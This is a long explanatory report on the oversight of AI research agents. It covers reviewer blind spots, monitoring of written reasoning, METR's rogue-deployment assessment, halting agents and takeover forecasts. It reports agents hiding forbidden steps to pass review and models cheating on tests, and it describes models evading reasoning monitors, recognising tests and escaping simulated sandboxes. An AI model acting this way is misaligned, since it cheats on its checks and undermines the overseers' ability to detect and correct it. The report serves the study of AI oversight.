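For *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The benchmark compares these with what human researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar topics and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that people pursued. Resembling human work isn't the same as being good, but experts who did not know which proposals came from AI also rated them below the human papers. The difference was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. This makes AI proposals hard for a busy reviewer to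 assess, because a quick read shows how well an idea is presented but not whether it will work.

### AI systems as reviewers

If people can't review all the research, companies can have AI review it. Suppose AI reviewers check all 4,000 results a week in the earlier example, and each catches 80% of the flaws. One reviewer would miss 0.8 flaws a week. If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, two would miss only 0.16 and three about 0.03. That would be better than the human reviewers did before output rose.

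Adding reviewers helps only if they overlook different flaws. Three copies of the same model might all overlook the same fifth of the flaws, in which case the second and third add nothing and 0.8 a week still get through. Even if every AI reviewer missed only the same tenth of flaws, the company would miss at least 0.4 a week no matter how many reviewers it ran.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared blind spots. Copies of a model have the same training, and different models may have learned from the same data or scoring system. Training on human approval teaches models to avoid the mistakes that people notice, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think of. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it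 is taking a test.

Shared errors are especially dangerous when someone combines many studies into one conclusion. Suppose ten tests each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But suppose the tests share an assumption about how models behave, with a 10% chance of being wrong and making every test useless. The chance that all ten miss the scheming is then a little over 10%, about a hundred times higher, even if every study reports its results correctly.

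Companies and evaluators already use AI to check AI of the same kind, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and approved the agents' code. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some had concealed a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get past the automated review. So the checks can catch some deliberate cheating, but the study cannot show how much they missed.

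Using AI reviewers from different developers should reduce the overlap. Human reviewers differ most from AI authors, and a company may get more from them if they read both the work that AI reviewers approved and the work they flagged.

### Carlsmith's plan and the replies to it

Most of this matters more for alignment research than for other research, because many researchers hope that AI will do the work of keeping later AI systems safe. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith examines whether people could trust the results. His aim is AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks building such AI is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and that it could then help with the harder problem.

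Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only have to check whether a number goes up. In what he calls normal science, people must interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but they can keep using experiments and mathematics to correct their mistakes, and they have a good track record. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can do little except think hard, and their progress has been much less clear.

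A lot of alignment research looks to him like normal science, so he proposes automating that part first. The resulting AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on oversight, such as testing whether debates between AI systems help people spot errors, or whether a model that has learned to solve easy problems honestly stays honest on harder ones. People would then use the methods that worked to evaluate conceptual research.

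People can also judge work partly by who produced it. An employer's checks may catch honest mistakes in a programmer's code but miss bugs the programmer has deliberately hidden. Those checks may still be enough if the employer has good reason to think the programmer is honest. Carlsmith hopes that studying models' behaviour and inner workings will provide similar reasons to trust AI. This is much harder if models are scheming, because they could behave well whenever they thought someone was studying them, or hold back their best research.

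He is somewhat reassured that companies face the same difficulty in every field where they want to automate expert work, which gives them a strong financial reason to solve it. But a mistake in a safety assessment could be irreversible, whereas one in ordinary AI research may waste a training run. The solution could also come after an intelligence explosion has used up most of the time alignment research needed.

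Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, even if the AI researchers are not scheming. They argue that work that looks straightforward is full of small judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and what counts as a failure. Anyone who reads only the results is relying on those choices. Under the plan, each generation of AI also helps certify the next, so one undetected error early on can affect everything after it.

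People can usually verify a flaw that an AI points out, but they cannot verify its claim that there are no others. Rewarding models for finding flaws therefore helps, but it does not reveal how many flaws they missed.

The August study supports the first step of Carlsmith's plan, but only for work measured by a numerical score. It gives no evidence about the next step, to conceptual research, and TASTE suggests that models are not yet ready for it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more hopeful about the present. It argues that people can still understand what models do by reading it directly, and that AI help is useful mainly because there is so much to read. If that is right, the volume of material is already a problem, while its difficulty will mostly become one later. Bodkin and colleagues also expect volume to become a problem before difficulty does.

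Carlsmith also expects that AI capable of causing a loss of control could do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so it could help with alignment by the time it became dangerous. This has already proved wrong for small losses of control, since GPT-5.6 Sol could take part in the Hugging Face attack but could not tell good safety proposals from bad ones. A takeover would require much more capable AI, whose research skills may have caught up by then. But it would be unwise to rely on this, because companies can use automatic checks to train AI to hack and have no such check for good judgement about research.

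### Measuring the oversight gap

Companies could at least find out whether their reviewers are falling behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. It distinguishes this gap from oversight capacity, which is how much oversight people could provide with their expertise, time and tools. A company with plenty of capacity may still have a wide gap if its managers decide that reviews take too long.

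Automation can narrow or widen the gap. It can free researchers from routine work, giving them more time for review, and AI agents leave much fuller records than people do. But it can also produce more work to review, make each decision more consequential and leave people without the hands-on experience they need to recognise mistakes. In experiments cited by Bodkin and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI while learning a new software library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

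Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how far AI influences major decisions, and which actions AI may take without approval. The most direct measure of review is to regularly re-examine a sample of AI-generated work and record how many defects it contained, what kind of review it had received, and how long the defects went unnoticed. This misses any defects that nobody ever finds.

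A company can test how well its reviewers catch flaws in automated research by having an AI system sabotage some of the work in a controlled setting and counting how much of the sabotage they find. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted flaws, their true success rate is probably between about 70% and 90%, at least for flaws like those. Natural flaws may be harder to find than any the testers thought to plant.

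Comparing two reviewers' findings can also help to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose each finds 20 flaws in the same work, and 16 of them are the same, so together they have found 24. The second reviewer has found 16 of the first one's 20, or 80%. If they work independently, the second reviewer has probably found about 80% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 25 and leaves one undiscovered. If they have the same blind spots, however, both will find the same 20, and the estimated total will be 20 regardless of how many they missed. AI reviewers with shared blind spots could therefore make it appear that no flaws remain when some do.

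Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures specifies when a company must stop. They propose "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts, much like students defending a thesis. An audit might last 90 minutes, and the researchers could not use AI to answer questions. They would have to know how they designed the work and why, but they would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which nobody fully understands. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the research.

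A small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Audits are much less suited to finding rare flaws. If one result in 1,000 is flawed, reviewers who never missed anything would need to check about 4,600 random results for a 99% chance of finding a flaw.

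No leading company has tried comprehension audits. Companies would have a strong incentive to weaken them, because one that insisted on understanding everything could fall behind one that did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators access similar to that of their own employees, but neither promise covers testing whether staff understand what they approve.

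## When people can no longer see or stop what research agents do

A company can keep control of a misbehaving research agent without understanding its research, as long as somebody notices what the agent is doing and stops it in time. People lose control if the agent does irreversible damage, or gets somewhere they can't stop it, before they can notice, decide to act and shut it down.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went twelve days without noticing its agents' attack on Hugging Face and let an earlier test continue despite an alarm.

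### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, and how well one would survive once people looked for it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

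An agent's means are the harmful actions it is able to take. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days online to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four attempts. Anthropic's best internal models also scored near chance when METR had them judge which of 32 plans for subverting the company's monitoring would work.

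Motive is whether agents would try to start a rogue deployment. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80% of the time. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. But an agent might start a small rogue deployment just to finish a task, since agents usually work within a budget of computing power and getting more could help.

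Opportunity depends on the company's safeguards. Monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though its quality varied. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. He concluded that monitoring could easily miss any one rogue action, but that a model would have to take so many to achieve anything meaningful that Anthropic would catch it within days, or weeks at most.

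If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each action, it has about an even chance of catching an agent within 14 actions and a 95% chance within 59. At 1% per action, it needs 69 and 299 actions to reach the same odds. A weak monitor can therefore protect a company against an agent that needs thousands of steps. This works only if the chances are independent, because a monitor that can't detect one kind of action will miss it however many times the agent repeats it.

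METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments at that time but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The Hugging Face attack mostly fits this picture, though with about 700 agents it was bigger than the word "small" suggests.

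METR says its exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved its own information for publication. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It was relatively reluctant to object to redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But no company had the right to approve the final report, though some had held that right under earlier arrangements.

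These compromises make the reassuring half of the finding harder to generalise, because a fifth company with much worse monitoring could have joined and then left without readers knowing.

### Why readable reasoning matters

METR says that if Anthropic's monitors had been able to read Rein's notes and brainstorming during his three weeks, they would have caught him almost immediately. Monitors often can read a model's equivalent, its written reasoning, which is why so many researchers care about keeping that reasoning readable.

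A language model normally puts each token it produces through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in a row. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as a person does long division on paper. In spring 2026 the best models at all four companies could carry out long chains of reasoning only this way. An elaborate plan to deceive people would presumably need a long chain too, so some of the plan should appear in the text.

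This helps only if the text contains the relevant information and the monitor understands it. The text does not have to record everything. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while multiplying long numbers. A monitor that already knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the calculation.

Nobody designed models to be easy to monitor in this way, and developers could lose the advantage by accident. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned that the ability to monitor a model's readable reasoning, or "chain of thought", might be fragile, and they asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways to lose this ability, including training a model against its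 own monitor and accidentally letting the reasoning influence the model's grade.

### How fast it is declining

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning text contained, even when asked to, and called this good news. Forkast reports that this ability has since risen, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 16.1% on one measure of it and GPT-6 Astra scoring 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol.

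OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, and it found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. That finding counts in Astra's favour, but relying on it means depending more on the model's good behaviour as that behaviour becomes harder to check.

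The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several developers' models and published the results on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

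AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so at most about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

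Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they anticipated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

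OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, investigated what makes models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It measured how much models can do without that reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and some architecture changes improved models' ability to work without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models could improve their control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

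If so, building better models leaves companies less able to see what the models do. Competition could make this worse, because a company that kept to more readable designs might fall behind. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he wants to prevent "a race into unmonitorability".

Developers may be able to recover part of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

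I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output | reasoning)

H is uncertainty in bits. If a model gives safe answers half the time and unsafe ones the other half, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If an observer who reads the reasoning can predict the answer correctly 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning provides about 0.53 bits of information about the answer. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to pass a monitor's checks. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It is unclear whether it would work on a model like Astra, which can do without much of the reasoning text.

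AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. The Stack reports that Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now".

### Models that recognise tests

A company that can read less of a model's reasoning has to rely more on tests, but tests are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside them. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same tendency in its newer models.

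Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use, and a test would expose 90% of such models. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test nine times out of ten and behaves well whenever it does. The test then exposes only 9% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance from 10% to 9.2%, even though the company sees the same clean result.

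A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does, so the 96% figure does not show that recognition is this damaging. A model that always suspected a test, even in real use, might even always behave well. But the Hugging Face agents expected an inspection and attacked anyway, which is a reason not to count on that.

OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by having other agents search for misbehaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts in May. The experts disagreed about whether controlled scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving give meaningful evidence, and about whether watching a model's actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm.

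### Coverage and false alarms

Monitoring also fails if it covers too few of the places where agents work. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps in July. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Monitoring every session creates another problem, because someone has to review the alarms. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, and ten are dangerous. A monitor that flags 90% of the dangerous sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones produces nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time, but they would dismiss all nine real ones.

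A second check helps a great deal. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people see about ten false alarms and eight real ones a day, although the two checks together miss nearly two dangerous sessions a day. OpenAI has built a system of this general kind. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. AI does most of the monitoring in such a system, so people depend on AI both to do the research and to tell them when the research has gone wrong.

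### The power to stop agents

Halting an agent usually means ending its processes, revoking its passwords and keys, and cutting its network access. In spring 2026 METR judged that companies could do this to any rogue deployment if they made it a priority. Shutdown would fail if agents had working copies on machines the company could not reach or did not know about, or if staff needed the same agents to run the shutdown systems.

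Even a successful halt may not last, as OpenAI found in July when its agents' message board came back. In practice, a company can stop its agents only if it can also find what they left behind and keep them off until it has fixed the cause.

### Whether anyone would use it

Halting research agents sets a company back further as AI does more of the work. If AI has doubled the pace of the company's research, switching all the agents off for two weeks loses two weeks of progress at the old pace. If AI has made research five times as fast, the same halt loses eight weeks of progress at that old pace. This assumes that staff can go straight back to working at the old pace by hand, which is less likely the longer they have relied on agents.

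The more a halt costs, the easier it is to ignore an alarm. Suppose a halt costs $50 million and the harm it might prevent would cost the company $1 billion. Halting pays if the chance of harm is above 5%. If the halt costs $200 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and a manager who sees a 10% chance of harm would no longer halt the agents. The company has even less reason to stop if outsiders would bear most of the harm, as Hugging Face did in July.

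Having a rival makes this worse, because the rival keeps advancing while work is halted. Managers might therefore keep full technical power over their agents for years but use it less and less.

Companies do sometimes hold back. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had already stopped using the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic later suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

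After agents in one of its own tests acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

These cases count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. Shelving a flagship model a few weeks before its release must have been expensive. But the delay was short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. Anthropic and AISI suspended particular activities rather than all work by agents, which is much cheaper. In every case, people had clear evidence of a problem before they acted. There is no public example of a leading company halting most of its automated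 research on suspicion alone, though a company might have to decide whether to do so if its monitors became unreliable.

### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can make it harder for a company to ignore its own alarms, but only if they know about the alarms, and for that they need better access than ordinary users have. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that OpenAI shows customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original text, and that some Anthropic models leave the reasoning out by default.

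The employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators would go well beyond what European rules require. According to TNW, companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on a model by the time it reaches the market, including five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer may have used the model for months by then. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

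The promises leave a lot to the companies' discretion. Evaluators with access still can't halt anything, and METR's later work at Anthropic shows that a company can let evaluators see the evidence and still redact most of what they found informative. Even so, a manager who knows that METR will read the logs has more reason to act on an alarm than one who doesn't.

### Proposals to slow down

A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but if they all pause, their relative positions stay about the same. In September, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue for something like a joint pause. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little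 as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*).

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

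perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and lower perplexity is better. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

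The choice of measure also affects how well people can see what models do. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. A limit on perplexity might therefore also slow that part of the decline in monitorability. But if companies made up for the limit with more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears, the resulting models could be better at controlling what they write, judging by OpenAI's own study. An agreement would need to limit or at least measure both perplexity and reinforcement learning.

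### Signs to watch

Some signs of whether oversight is eroding or holding are already measurable.

| What to watch | Eroding | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without text | Models solve longer and longer problems without writing | Growth stalls, or training makes the text informative again |
| Misbehaviour that testers plant | Monitors catch a falling share | Monitors catch most of it, even from the newest models |
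| Time to notice an incident | Weeks, and outsiders often notice first | Hours, and the company notices first |
| Response to alarms | Staff let agents run until there is proof of harm | Staff halt first and investigate afterwards |
| Working without agents | Nobody has tried it recently | Regular drills show that essential work continues |
| Outside evaluators | More redactions and fewer companies taking part | Unedited reasoning and reports that companies cannot veto |

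The record of 2026 is poor by the third measure, as the Hugging Face attack and Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police show.

Companies would have to publish much of this information for outsiders to use it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the monitoring of reasoning into five successive conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and proposes an indicator for each. If several indicators get worse together, the earliest failed condition shows where monitoring first failed. AISI warned in May that companies could lose some oversight without noticing, because they do not routinely track many of the properties it depends on.

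METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026. The main question is whether it will still find that a company determined to shut down a rogue deployment could do so. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part the first time, so it would also be informative if any of them didn't take part again.

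## Near or distant: the forecasts and the arguments

By late 2026, people who follow AI closely disagreed about whether and when humans would lose control of it, with forecasts ranging from the following spring to never. They were often forecasting different events, which explains only part of the range.

### Forecasts of months and a few years

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave one of the earliest dates. On 12 September he wrote that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes his estimate that this could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more as AI became more powerful. On Apollo Research's scale, $300 billion in damage scores 78, well above the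 limit for deviation. If people could eventually remove the botnet, this would be a bounded loss of control.

Amodei presented this as a worry about what a swarm might be able to do. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so events have not yet tested it. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that experts doubt such a botnet is feasible. One difficulty is scale. The Mirai botnet of 2016 caused serious disruption with about 600,000 devices at its peak, but billions of devices are online. Another is that leading models need data-centre chips, so hijacked routers could pass on an agent's instructions but couldn't run the agent. Defenders could cut the agent off if they found the servers running it, unless it had hijacked enough data centres to keep moving.

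On 9 November, Paul Christiano began a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a takeover as he defines it, AI systems would control the Earth as humans do now, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. Christiano thinks many people might well die, but he would count it as a takeover even if nobody did. Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, also said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it, according to Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*.

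Christiano puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so a chance near 50% requires a risk that starts higher, grows, or both. Christiano has said that the risk would start higher and that it would grow.

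Christiano's date is early mainly because he expects superintelligence early. He gives it about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down, and thinks people would quite likely lose control during the intelligence explosion that produced it. He agrees with those who connect loss of control to a singularity, but thinks the singularity could come next year, and that AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control.

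The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect something similar. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. It has two endings. In one, companies race ahead and AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other the leading company slows down and people keep control. The forecasters' single most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, but their median dates were later.

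In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's dates became slightly earlier again in August, when they began extrapolating from how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

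In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. Others moved their dates for the same reason, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

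Neither of these milestones is a loss of control. A company whose AI systems do better research than its human researchers could still understand and direct the systems' work, though doing so would be much harder.

### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known opposing view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the term allows for large effects. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

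Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, however fast the methods improve, because inventions take time to have their full effect. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people then have to decide whether to use those products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage can go only so fast. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rebuild their factories to suit them.

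Slow adoption would give people time to learn how to keep control. Companies have commercial reasons to avoid AI they can't rely on, and they can use familiar controls such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. Controlling AI would become a growing share of people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as their median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it and make no claims about what comes after it.

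The argument works best for outcomes that depend on wide adoption, such as gradual disempowerment. It works less well inside AI companies, which are the first to use what they invent and where agents can take over a large part of the research within months. Agents can also break into an organization that never chose to use them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Limited permissions might have stopped them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably point out, but OpenAI had every reason to know about such precautions and still left gaps.

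In November 2026, while announcing a new research organisation, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay rejected the idea of a "fast takeoff", but the three authors now take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously enough to test for it.

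The first tests by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The researchers see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with checkable answers, where progress has been rapid. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models.

### Different words and different predictions

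| Who | What they expect | When | Degree of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Agents able to take over the internet with a botnet | Possibly between March and September 2027 | Bounded |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% by November 2027; about 50% by November 2029 at full speed | Permanent |
| AI Futures Project | AI research that no longer needs people | Probably in 2027, without a slowdown | None in itself |
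| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large economic and social effects | Over decades | None for society as a whole |

Several of these forecasts could come true together. A botnet might do $300 billion in damage in 2027 while most hospitals and law firms were still working out how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect accidents, could call the botnet a very bad one. Amodei would call it a loss of control, and they might disagree about what to do about it. Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI doesn't conflict with Christiano's three years for a takeover, because AI wouldn't have to be self-sufficient to take over.

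The terminology also causes confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that little will happen, although the word "normal" suggests it. They call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, but they could reject the concept and still believe that a large number of very good hacking agents would be dangerous.

Two of the disagreements are about facts. The first is whether AI will soon be able to do open-ended research. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, reviewers should start accepting the AI agents' papers that year. If reviewers are still rejecting them at the end of the year, the forecast will look wrong. The second is whether ability developed in a data centre would be enough to overpower people outside it. Christiano thinks it probably would be, while Kapoor and colleagues think the world has too many bottlenecks for AI to transform it by itself. Evidence about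 the first question will arrive steadily, but there may be very little about the second until an AI system tries to overpower people.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the disagreement has less to do with technology than with philosophical views about how technology changes history. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "sceptics", who differ over whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether progress keeps accelerating. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

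Fisher and Severini's best example is Henry Adams, a historian who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. He extended the trend to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Any forecast that extends a doubling time deserves some of the same suspicion, but Adams had no way to check whether thought was accelerating, while today's forecasters can measure at least part of what they extrapolate. Since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, measurements of AI-assisted research have made part of this dispute empirical. Their description still fits the dispute over what happens once capable AI is used outside the laboratory.

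### What surveys of researchers show

AI researchers' answers to surveys about automation depend heavily on the wording of the question. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, which they called the full automation of labour. That forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

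The 69-year gap makes little sense, since an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were only about what would be feasible.

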